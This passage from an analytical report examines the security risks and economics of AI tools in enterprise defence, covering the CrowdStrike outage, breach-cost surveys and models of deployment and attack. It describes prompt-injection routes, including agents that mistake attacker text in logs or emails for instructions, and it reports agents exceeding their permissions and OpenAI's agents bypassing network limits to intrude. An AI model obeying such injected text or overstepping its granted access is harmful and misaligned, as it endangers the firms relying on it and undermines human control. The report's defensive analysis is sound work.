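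CrowdStrike describes one attack on an AI security tool. Attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI sorting incoming mail, so that it would let the message through. CrowdStrike says such attempts have not yet worked consistently at scale. Its report also covers a counterfeit version of a tool that connects AI agents to an email service. The counterfeit passed users' messages to an attacker. The agents worked as intended, but someone had installed the wrong tool.

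### The July 2024 update failure

Security software often has more access than an office assistant, because it has to watch other programs and block them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its EDR product, and Windows machines that loaded the update crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart without help. Staff had to repair these one by one, which took some organisations days.

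A faulty file caused the crash, not an attacker or AI. CrowdStrike sells Falcon as an AI-driven product, and it does contain machine-learning models, but the file held ordinary rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's own review, the rules referred to 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have touched. An error in the program that checked such files had let this one through.

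The way CrowdStrike delivered the file made the failure much worse. It shipped its machine-learning models with full software releases, which customers could postpone, but it sent detection rules as rapid updates to protect all customers quickly against new attacks. These updates reached even customers who had postponed the latest release. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing them in stages and has given customers more control over when they arrive.

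A security product built on a language model could fail in a similar way. If a vendor replaces the model behind its triage product, the change may reach all its customers on the same day, and a model that handles one kind of alert badly will do so at every firm. A bad triage model that only gives advice wastes time and misses attacks, but one that can isolate machines could stop many companies from working at once.

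Comparing breach rates would miss losses from outages caused by security software. If a firm's EDR software takes it offline for three days, the firm has not suffered a breach, and the software may still have an excellent record of stopping intruders.

### From reading to changing

A tool with read-only access can leak the data it reads or give a wrong answer. Permission to change firewalls or accounts adds the risk that the tool could let an attacker in, remove evidence or lock out responders.

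| What the tool can do | Harm if an attacker misleads it or takes it over | Control that limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, mail or files | Leaks data or dismisses a real attack | Narrow the records it can see; block routes for sending data out |
| Isolate machines or lock accounts | Shuts out staff or stops business systems | Cap the number of actions; make them expire |
| Create accounts, grant rights or open firewalls | Gives the attacker lasting access | Require approval in a separate system |
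| Install or update software everywhere | Disables or compromises every machine | Release in stages; keep a way to reverse the change |

Letting a security tool isolate machines is much safer than letting it open firewalls, because a tool that can only tighten security cannot give an intruder new access. An attacker could still do serious damage by tricking the tool into locking out the whole security team.

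OODA Loop's brief argues that the abused tools in the CrowdStrike figure could only read data, while the security agents now on sale can rewrite firewall rules, though it notes that nobody has yet exploited such agents in production at scale. The warning about security agents is reasonable, but the brief overstates the contrast, because a coding assistant can usually change files and run commands with its user's rights, and a programmer's rights may include access to a firm's cloud systems.

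There is some experimental evidence for the danger. In Balassone and colleagues' contests, attackers often took over the defenders' machine-management tool, which was conventional software. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes research by the security company Tenet on a failure specific to AI. A firewall blocks a malicious request and logs it, and an AI agent with broad access later reads the log and mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction. Tenet, which is a vendor, estimates that this could lead to a full takeover of a company's domain, but the estimate describes potential harm, not an attack on a real firm.

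A simple calculation shows how much the level of access matters. Suppose an agent that isolates machines on its own saves a firm $50,000 a year in breach costs. If a takeover of that agent would cost $5 million, the saving disappears once the yearly chance of a takeover passes 1%. If the firm limits the agent so that a takeover would cost $500,000, the saving survives until the chance reaches 10%. (The figures are invented, and a more limited agent would probably save less.)

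### Why prompt injection may be permanent

A firm cannot just wait for vendors to fix prompt injection. David C's NCSC blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the text as data, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

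Training and filters can make an attack harder. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product that claims to stop the problem completely. He advises firms to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

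The blog also includes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have no access to sensitive tools. A triage agent has to read text written by intruders, so under a strict reading of the rule it could not lock an account or isolate a machine.

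A firm could keep some of the speed by letting the model read the hostile material but return only one of a few fixed answers, such as "isolate this machine" or "ask a person". An ordinary program would then check the answer against limits that the model cannot change. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but could not invent a new command.

### What surveys say about agents' access

Many firms seem to be some way from this kind of design. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In the survey, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks need, but only 21% agreed strongly. These figures measure respondents' opinions, not the share of agents with too much access. Of the respondents, 18% said their organisation used no agents. Aembit, which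 sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The answers about practice are more useful. Asked how their agents identify themselves to other systems, 43% of respondents reported shared accounts, 36% dedicated identities, and 31% a human user's identity (they could choose more than one answer). An agent working under an employee's identity can reach everything that employee can. A third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. Credentials that rarely change were the weakness that made the Drift tokens so valuable. Half had agents for security or monitoring, but Baron does not report whether those agents were better controlled than the rest.

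Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) has as its headline finding that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell AI agents' actions from people's. That figure covers everyone except the 32% who said they could tell "very clearly", so it may include some who can usually tell.

Other surveys give conflicting results. In a poll of 202 IT and security leaders for the vendor Cequence, 94% were confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). People may believe that agents in general have too much access but that their own do not. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had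 exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned that survey. An agent cannot exceed a technical limit that works, so these firms had probably granted more access than they meant to or relied on written instructions.

All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their surveys describe. IBM's research on breached firms also points to missing access controls.

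### Least privilege, human approval and separate controls

The usual reply to the claim that AI tools add risk is that firms can limit what the tools can do, and the cases above support this, especially for least privilege. Okta's address restriction made a stolen token useless, and Gemini's folder limit stopped a search for secrets. Neither control depended on a model recognising an attack. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident response business, likewise finds that the most pressing problems are rarely new kinds of attack on AI.

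Least privilege also makes AI tools less useful. A triage agent that can see only a few systems will miss connections between events, and an assistant that cannot open shared documents can help with fewer tasks. Firms can reduce this problem by granting access for one task at a time and letting it expire, but only 32% of Baron's respondents named short-lived access among the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely.

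Human approval protects less than it seems to. About 53% of Baron's respondents required it for agents' most sensitive actions. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted planted errors 46% of the time. If people approved harmful actions at the same rate, and an attacker got the agent to propose three harmful changes, the chance of rejecting all three would be about 16%. Approval works much better if one suspicious request suspends the agent until someone has investigated. David C suggests that firms log an agent's failed actions and treat them as an early warning, since attackers usually need several tries.

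Approval also takes time, and an average criminal intruder spreads within half an hour. A sensible compromise is to let an agent isolate a single laptop without approval, because staff can easily reverse that, but require approval for anything that grants access or affects many machines. The approver should see the original records as well as the agent's summary, since an attacker who has misled the agent has also influenced the summary.

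Controls are separate if they keep working when the AI tool fails or acts against the firm, as the limits on Hugging Face's cloud account did in July. A security agent should not be able to edit its own permissions or delete its own logs, and the firm should be able to revoke the agent's access using an account the agent does not control. In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents could disable an agent's identity, 33% could change its access rules while it was running, and 7% had no clear way to revoke its access.

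## What breach surveys and insurance claims show

IBM's annual study of breached organisations reports what breaches cost firms. Security teams use it to justify next year's budget, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data. IBM, which sells security software and services, pays for the study, analyses the results and publishes them. In the 2026 edition, the average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier and the highest in the series.

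### Whom Ponemon interviewed and what it counted

Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security leaders and executives at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). That period ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the figures reflect neither.

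IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that may expose personal, financial or confidential records, and its sample included only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The crashes after CrowdStrike's faulty update would not count, because stopping a machine does not by itself expose records.

The researchers added up the cost of four activities. In 2025, detecting and investigating a breach cost $1.47 million on average, lost business $1.38 million, the response afterwards (such as legal fees, fines and help for customers) $1.20 million, and notifying people and regulators $0.39 million. Respondents marked their estimates on a number line, and the researchers extrapolated the value of lost customers. The totals are therefore estimates by people who know the incident, and may differ a good deal from a firm's accounts.

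IBM also warns that the sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and it believes the sample leans towards firms with mature security programmes. Ponemon recruits a new set of organisations each year and matches them to earlier samples on features such as size and industry, but part of any change between years may still come from the different mix of firms. Some national figures come from very small groups. IBM (2026) includes 34 organisations from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg combined.

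The table compares the last two editions. Its 2026 column draws on IBM's global press release (2026) and summaries by the law firms Alston & Bird (2026) and Baker Donelson (*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). Shadow AI is AI that staff use without their employer's approval.

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
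| Average time to identify and contain a breach | 241 days | 247 days |
| Attackers used AI | 16% of breaches | One in four malicious breaches |
| Average cost when attackers used AI | $4.49 million | About $6 million |
| Breach aimed at the firm's AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those firms without proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
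| Cost gap between extensive users of security AI and non-users | $1.90 million | $1.93 million |
| Time gap between the same groups | 80 days | 65 days |

### How firms know that an attack used AI

The claim that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled is based on what the victims believed. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) words it more carefully than IBM: more than one in four organisations with a malicious attack "reported that it was AI‑driven". Many of them may have had little evidence, because AI use often leaves no trace in a victim's logs.

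Deepfakes are the easiest AI-enabled attacks to identify, since a firm can ask the real executive whether he made the call. They were 45% of the AI-enabled attacks, according to Baker Donelson, while malware and phishing were 19% each. AI-written emails may look just like human ones, so firms could be missing many of these attacks. They could also be blaming AI for ordinary deception, since being fooled by AI may be less embarrassing to admit. Almost two-thirds of the attacks counted were deepfakes or phishing, which trick people, so the count is weak evidence about AI agents that break into networks.

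The reported 56% increase in AI-enabled attacks is also uncertain. It matches a rise from 16% to 25%, but IBM described the 16% as a share of all breaches and the 25% as a share of malicious breaches, which made up 55% of all breaches in 2026. If both descriptions are accurate, the AI-enabled share of all breaches fell slightly, from 16% to about 14%. If the 16% was also a share of malicious breaches, the AI-enabled share of all breaches rose from about 8% to 14%. IBM presumably used the same base in both years, but its published wording does not make this clear.

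AI-driven attacks cost about $50,000 more than the average breach in 2025 and about $1 million more in 2026. IBM compares the $6 million cost of AI-driven attacks with the average for all breaches, including staff mistakes and system failures, which tend to cost less. Alston & Bird instead describes the $1 million as the gap between AI-driven and traditional malicious attacks, which would be a fairer comparison. Some of the extra $1 million probably also reflects which firms the attackers chose. Critical infrastructure sectors, especially finance and energy, suffered 62% of the AI-driven attacks, and the average breach in finance cost $6.3 million regardless of method.

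AI-driven attacks can explain only part of the $0.55 million rise in the average cost of a breach, to $4.99 million, although Claims Journal writes as though they caused the rise. If these attacks made up 14% of breaches and cost $6 million each, the other breaches averaged about $4.83 million. Even if AI caused the whole difference between the two groups, it added roughly $0.16 million to the overall average.

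### Breaches aimed at a firm's own AI

More than a fifth of the organisations in the 2026 sample reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. The most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. The Salesloft Drift thefts involved compromised connections.

IBM's best-known figure on AI breaches is that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach in 2025 lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. About 78 of the 600 organisations in the study had such a breach, so all but about two of them lacked the controls. The figure alone doesn't show that missing controls make a breach more likely, because firms that avoided such breaches may have lacked the controls too.

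IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of all organisations in its sample used access controls on AI models and data, but only 8% of those with an AI-related breach had proper ones. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without.

This large gap supports the case for least privilege. However, the questions may have used different standards, and a firm that has just suffered a breach through an AI tool is likely to judge its controls inadequate. The sample also includes no firms that avoided a breach.

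In 2025, IBM found that breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at firms with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at firms with little or none. The $670,000 difference is often misread as the amount shadow AI adds to a breach. Firms whose staff use many unapproved tools may be badly supervised in other ways, which would raise their costs even if the tools played no part. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the overall average. In 2026, such breaches cost $5.39 million, or $400,000 above the average, and the share of firms reporting them more than doubled, perhaps because staff used more unapproved AI or because firms began to look for it.

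### Why the $1.93 million saving does not mean fewer breaches

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) lists a saving of $1.93 million for organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security, compared with organisations that used neither. IBM also calls these tools "among the most effective ways to reduce breach impact", which treats them as the cause of the difference. The category includes ordinary automation, so AI's share of the saving is unknown.

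Every organisation in Ponemon's sample had suffered a breach, so the survey can't show whether firms with AI security tools have fewer breaches. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 firms without the tools have a breach in a year. The number among 1,000 firms with the tools could be 50, 100 or 150, and the interviews could still produce the same average costs. Comparing breach rates would also require data on firms that had no breach, which Ponemon did not interview.

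Most of the tools in use also act too late to prevent entry. IBM reports that more than half of organisations use AI agents to detect and contain threats, while only 18% use them to manage software flaws. In Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025), IBM vice president Vishal Kamat attributed the fall in breach costs largely to firms resolving incidents faster with AI. He made no claim about the number of breaches.

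The figures on detection time are better evidence for the tools. In 2025, firms that used them extensively took 153 days on average to identify a breach and 51 to contain it, while firms that did not use them took 212 and 72. The extensive users identified breaches about two months earlier, but 153 days is still far too late to stop an intruder from spreading.

Earlier detection can also lower the average cost of a breach without saving anyone money. Suppose that firms without the tools notice ten breaches at $5.5 million each. Firms with the tools have the same ten breaches at the same cost, but also notice five small ones, at $0.5 million each, that the other firms miss. Their average is $3.8 million, which looks like a saving of $1.7 million per breach, although their total cost is higher. Ponemon leaves out very small breaches, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

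Firms that buy security AI differ from other firms in ways that affect costs. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a catalogue of studies of AI adoption, summarises one by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini that used a French survey of firms' technology. Firms that had data security systems in 2018 were more likely to adopt AI for the first time in 2020. The study covers AI in general, not security products, but it suggests that firms with better security were more likely to buy AI later. A British study in the same catalogue found that AI adopters were larger and more productive than other firms.

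The 2025 IBM figures show several such differences that could affect breach costs. Breaches cost $1.57 million less at firms with few security staff shortages than at firms with severe ones. They cost $1.13 million less at firms that built security into their software development, and $0.92 million less at firms that made heavy use of log-analysis systems. A well-run firm is likely to do all of these and use AI as well, so the savings attributed to AI and to each of these practices probably overlap.

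IBM also estimated how much each of 30 factors, taken one at a time, raised or lowered the cost of a breach relative to the average. In these estimates, AI-driven insights lowered the cost by about $224,000, close to the reductions for encryption ($208,000) and staff training ($192,000), while adopting AI tools raised it by about $194,000. The two AI effects nearly cancel out, and both are much smaller than $1.9 million. The estimates still do not separate cause from coincidence.

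### How much riskier the tools could be

In 2025 the average breach cost $5.52 million at firms that used no security AI or automation and $3.62 million at firms that used them extensively. At those averages, a rise of about 52% in the chance of a breach would cancel the saving from using the tools. For example, a firm with a 10% chance of a breach each year has an expected annual loss of $552,000 without the tools, which is the chance of a breach times its average cost. With the tools, the expected loss would be the same if the chance were 15.2%.

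The simplest calculation for 2026 uses the overall average of $4.99 million as the cost without the tools. Subtracting $1.93 million gives a cost of $3.06 million with them, and 4.99 ÷ 3.06 is 1.63, so the break-even is 63%. This overstates the break-even, because the overall average includes firms that already use the tools, and firms without them must have paid more. A vendor quoted by Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, says that 36% of organisations used security AI extensively, and IBM says that about a quarter did not use it at all. If the remaining firms' costs fell between those of the other two groups, firms without the tools paid $5.7 million to $6.4 million on average, and the break-even is between about 43% and 51%.

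These thresholds apply only if the tools caused the whole cost gap. If the tools caused half of it, the 2025 threshold drops from 52% to about 21%.

IBM's sample gives a rough idea of whether AI could raise the chance of a breach that much. In 2026, 21% of the breached organisations reported a breach aimed at their AI systems. If none of these firms would otherwise have suffered a breach, AI raised the number of breached firms from 79 to 100, or by about 27%. That is an overestimate for security tools, because the 21% covers every kind of AI system and some of the intruders would have found another way in. A security tool with narrow access probably stays well below the threshold, but one that can change accounts and firewalls across a whole company might not.

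A firm saves $1.93 million only in a year when it has a breach. With a 10% annual chance of a breach, the expected saving is $193,000 a year, and with a 2% chance it is about $39,000. SecureWorld suggests that boards compare the figure of nearly $2 million with the cost of tools and staff, which would exaggerate the yearly benefit tenfold in the first case and fiftyfold in the second.

### What insurance claims can add

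To measure the chance of a breach, researchers need records that include firms that had none, such as those held by cyber insurers. An insurer knows which customers made claims and can ask applicants about their security controls before offering cover. It can then compare how often customers with and without a given control make claims. Dividing the total paid out by the number of customers also gives an average loss per firm, which is much closer to expected loss than IBM's cost per breach.

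Claims data would still need careful handling. Insurers may refuse applicants who lack a basic control such as EDR, leaving few firms without it for comparison. Applicants may overstate their controls to get a lower premium, and customers may not report losses below their deductible. Customers with one control also tend to have others, as in IBM's sample, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each.

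Isolating the effect of AI would be even harder. A lower claim rate among EDR users would reflect the combined effects of machine learning, ordinary detection rules, and staff who respond to alerts. An insurer would have to ask whether a customer's tools use AI, what they are allowed to do on their own, and which other AI systems have access to the customer's data. If it skipped the last question, it could miss breaches that the customer's AI had made possible.

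An insurer would also need many customers to detect a tool's effect. In an invented example where 2% of customers make a claim each year and a tool cuts this to 1.5%, the insurer would need about 10,800 customers with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence would be stronger if the insurer followed the same customers before and after they bought the tool and compared them with similar customers who bought it later.

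IBM's surveys and the adoption studies in the catalogue do not isolate the effect of AI security tools on the probability of a breach. The French and British studies measured which firms adopted AI but did not count breaches.

### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial regulator. They can face legal liability for misleading statements. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures cited by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*

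That rise is weak evidence that the firms themselves became riskier. Earlier research reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues found that firms that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to have a breach later. The connection weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose such risks whatever their exposure. A warning that 72% of large companies make may do little to identify the vulnerable ones. Companies also have a reason to include it, since another study in the review found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

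Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the risks companies warn about in their filings match what goes wrong. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one harmful incident. They used language models to label the type of risk in each incident and each filing, and the labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the incident. For half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either set of filings.

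Companies did better on technical failures, which include attacks on AI systems as well as errors and false output. Their filings covered the type of risk in 67% of these cases, but the coverage can be very general. Meta's annual report of January 2026 mentions "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", and the researchers classed this as a hypothetical risk because Meta did not say that it had happened. Investors can learn from this that Meta uses AI agents and knows they can fail, but not how much access the agents have.

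Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so filings are a poor way to count breaches that came through AI. A firm that has reported no such breach may still have had one. An investor or insurer who wants to know would have to ask the firm directly.

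## Economic models of the risk

Surveys and filings record what happened to firms after they made their choices. An economist can instead make assumptions about what a firm gains and loses by using AI, then calculate what it would choose and how much risk it would carry. The results depend on those assumptions, but anyone can inspect and change them.

### A firm that chooses its own exposure

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). The firm takes three other variables as given. AI capability (θ) is how productive each deployed system is. Readiness (μ) covers well-organised processes and other conditions that make AI useful without making a breach worse. Loss severity (λ) is how much damage a breach would do, given the firm's access controls and the barriers between its systems. A weakness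 like Hugging Face's single credential with administrator rights over several clusters makes λ high. All five variables are index numbers, not dollar amounts.

The firm's profit is:

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit from AI. The second, α²/2, is the cost of reorganising work around AI, and this cost grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss, in which α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach and λαθ is the cost of a breach. The last term is security spending. Wider deployment raises the expected loss by adding places to attack and by letting an intruder reach more.

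To find the firm's best choice, hold deployment fixed and ask how much defence is worth buying. One more unit of defence costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + d)². The firm should keep spending until the two are equal, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). So:

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

Putting this into the formula for breach probability gives:

p* = 1/√(λθ)

Deployment has dropped out. A firm that doubles its deployment also doubles its defence spending, which leaves the breach probability where it was. The expected loss is now α√(λθ), and defence spending and expected loss together come to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting that from the benefits leaves a profit of (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2, which is highest when:

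α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The maximum profit is half the square of α*.

These formulas apply when λθ is above 1. At or below 1, even the first unit of defence costs at least as much as it saves, so the firm buys none and deploys α* = μ + θ(1 − λ). The breach probability is then 1, but it covers only the extra exposure that AI creates, so a value of 1 means that the firm leaves that exposure undefended, not that a breach is certain. Choi assumes that λ is less than μ + 1, so some deployment is always worthwhile.

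### Fewer breaches, larger losses

The table applies the formulas to two firms as the AI available to them improves. The firms have the same readiness (μ = 3) but different loss severity.

| Loss severity (λ) | AI capability (θ) | Deployment (α) | Defence spending (d) | Breach probability | Expected loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 3.07 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
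| 2 | 8 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 0.25 | 16.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.50 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 6.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 16.00 | 32.00 |

At the firm with high severity, the breach probability falls by about two-thirds as capability rises from 1 to 8, but the expected loss grows fivefold because the loss per breach rises about 15-fold, from 4.3 to 64. A board that tracked only the number of breaches would wrongly conclude that the firm had become safer.

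As AI becomes more capable, deployment at this firm first falls from 2.17 to 2, then rises to 4. Choi calls the fall the deployment paradox, since one would expect a firm to use more AI as it improves. The benefit of AI grows in proportion to capability, while the security cost grows with the square root of capability, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Deployment falls while θ is below λ.

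The dip here is only about 8%, but it also lowers profit. A firm with a system at capability 1 would lose money by replacing it with one at capability 2, and would gain only if the new system's capability were above about 3.3. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap, in which the firm keeps its older AI because its controls cannot contain the newer one cheaply enough.

The low-severity firm has no dip, because the paradox occurs only when λ is above 1. At capabilities 2 and 8 the two firms happen to have the same expected loss, but the low-severity firm has twice the deployment and four times the profit. Its breach probability is higher throughout, because a breach would do less damage and so justifies less defence. Insurers who compared only how often the two firms made claims could therefore mistake the low-severity firm, which contains breaches better, for the more careless one.

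### Why access carries the result

The paradox depends on θ appearing in the cost of a breach. Choi uses the term "authority exposure" for the data an AI system can see, the workflows it can reach and the actions it can take, and assumes that firms give more capable systems more of it before their controls are ready. More capable systems then make breaches worse because they have more access.

Choi also tests a version in which authority exposure is θ raised to a power γ, which the main version sets at 1. If γ is 0, controls have separated capability from access, so a more capable system gets no more access than a less capable one. In the example with λ = 2, deployment then rises with capability from 2.17 to 3.17 to 9.17, and profit at the highest capability is 42 instead of 8. The expected loss still grows, from 3.07 to 12.97, but only because the firm uses more AI. The loss per unit of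 deployment stays at 1.41, whereas it reaches 4 when γ is 1.

Whether firms give more capable AI more access is an open question. Choi says the assumption describes some firms, not all, and cites surveys in which most organisations reported weak controls over AI. Those surveys do not show that access rises with capability, as Choi acknowledges, and no existing dataset records both. The Salesloft Drift thefts are closer to the case where γ is 0, because a more capable chat agent holding the same tokens would have exposed the same customer records.

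OpenAI's agents present a different problem because the AI itself was the intruder. They started with no direct internet access and used their skill to get it. Limiting a system's access does not fully stop damage from growing with capability if a capable enough system can get around the limit. Choi leaves this possibility out, so the calculation with γ at 0 is probably too optimistic for firms that run the strongest agents.

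Better containment also becomes more valuable as AI improves. In the example with λ = 2, a small reduction in λ is worth 1.5 per unit to the firm at capability 1, and 8 at capability 8. But rebuilding access controls costs more the further a firm goes, so even a well-run firm may rationally stop before closing the gap. Choi concludes that rules requiring least privilege and separated systems would work better than rules requiring firms to spend more on security, since extra spending raises d without necessarily lowering λ.

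Some of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Salesloft's customers. Suppose outsiders lose 0.5 for every 1 the firm loses. With both λ and θ at 2, the firm would still choose a deployment of 2, but the best level for the firm and outsiders combined would be about 1.1. A regulator who could not control the firm's defence spending would limit deployment to 1.

### The calibration

Choi uses IBM's 2024 breach costs to set a loss severity, λ, for each of four industries, with λ = 1 for the worldwide average of $4.88 million. Choi sets both readiness and capability to 2, and without security risk every industry would choose a deployment level of 4.

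| Industry | Average breach cost | λ | Deployment | Breach probability | Would it upgrade from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.98 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.84 | 0.63 | No |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |

The ranking of the industries comes from IBM's data, but the points at which their behaviour changes depend on setting the average λ at 1. If retail were set at 1 instead, the other three industries would all have a λ of about 1.6 or more. If healthcare were set at 1, no industry would show a dip. Choi says that the thresholds depend on the scaling and that the figures are not estimates of what industries do. Financial services also refuses the new system by only a small margin, with a profit of 1.69 from it and 1.76 from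 the old one.

A breach in the model costs λαθ, so an industry's average breach cost depends on both how much AI its firms use and how severe a breach would be. IBM's averages also cover breaches of every kind, most of which did not involve AI.

Choi proposes a way to test the model. If the model is right, improvements in AI should raise deployment less, or even lower it, in industries where breaches are expensive. This pattern should be weaker at firms with good controls. The test would require measuring capability, access and controls separately.

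### From AI in general to AI security tools

The model covers a single period, so firms do not learn from breaches or improve their controls over time. It treats all AI deployment alike and leaves out the use of AI in defence, so it cannot show whether an AI security tool is worth buying. A small addition to the model, which is not in Choi's paper, gives a rough indication.

Suppose a tool makes each unit of defence spending as effective as k units. Repeating the derivation gives α* = θ + μ + 1/k − 2√(λθ/k). For the firm with λ and θ at 2, a tool that doubles the effect of its spending (k = 2) lowers the breach probability from 0.50 to 0.35. The expected loss falls much less, from 4 to 3.78, because the firm responds by deploying a third more AI. Its profit, before the cost of the tool, rises from 2 to 3.57.

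That gain assumes the tool adds no risk. If the tool's access to the firm's systems makes a breach more severe, the gain disappears once λ rises by more than 53%, to about 3.06. This supports the earlier case for narrow permissions, though the threshold depends on the invented numbers.

### Attackers who respond

In Choi's model, attackers do not react to anything the firm does. Choi suggests that more capable attackers would make the paradox worse but leaves the analysis to others.

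Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who also invests in AI. The investment makes attacks stronger and makes the defender's AI less effective, as when attackers test malware against security products before using it. Take a firm with a 20% chance of a breach before either side uses AI. In Bono's formula, defences that quadruple the weight on the firm's side cut this to 5.9%. If AI then doubles the attacker's strength, the chance rises to 11.1%, and if it also halves the added protection from the firm's AI, the chance is 16.7%. (The inputs are invented.)

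The more defensive AI a firm uses, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it, so a firm's spending can provoke attackers to spend more. In many cases this escalation is limited. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that attackers first match a defender's spending, then cut back, and finally give up once an attack is no longer profitable. Bono finds that if attackers can wear down defences easily enough, both sides keep spending heavily in an expensive stalemate.

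Bono finds that the best level of security spending is higher when the attacker adapts, so economists who ignore this may recommend too little. In a standard model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, a firm spends at most about 37% of what it would expect to lose without any defence. In Choi's model the limit is 25%.

Bono's main result is that if a firm separately defends each place an attacker can try, its protection weakens as AI tools add more of them. If a warning in one place fully informs detection everywhere else, the number of places doesn't matter. Real firms fall between these two cases, and Hugging Face's triage system, which connected weak signals from different tools, was an attempt to reach the second. Bono also argues, without a formal proof, that firms spend too much on private defences that only divert attackers to other targets, and too little on sharing warnings. Sharing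 helps less when an intruder tampers with software before firms install it, because the warnings come only after the compromise.

Cheap attacks also change how a firm should spend its security budget. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a model in which a defender divides its money between discovering weaknesses and responding to intrusions. At the lowest attack cost tested, all the extra money should go to response. This cut the expected time an intruder had control from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with a defender who could only improve discovery. The result holds for one set of chosen values, but it agrees with the cases where somebody had a warning and acted late.

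### Attack first, defence later

AI may also change the balance between attackers and defenders by letting both do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both increase their effort, attackers tend to benefit at first and defenders later.

Their cybersecurity example concerns unknown software flaws. A system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has not found. Until either side has found every flaw, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N.

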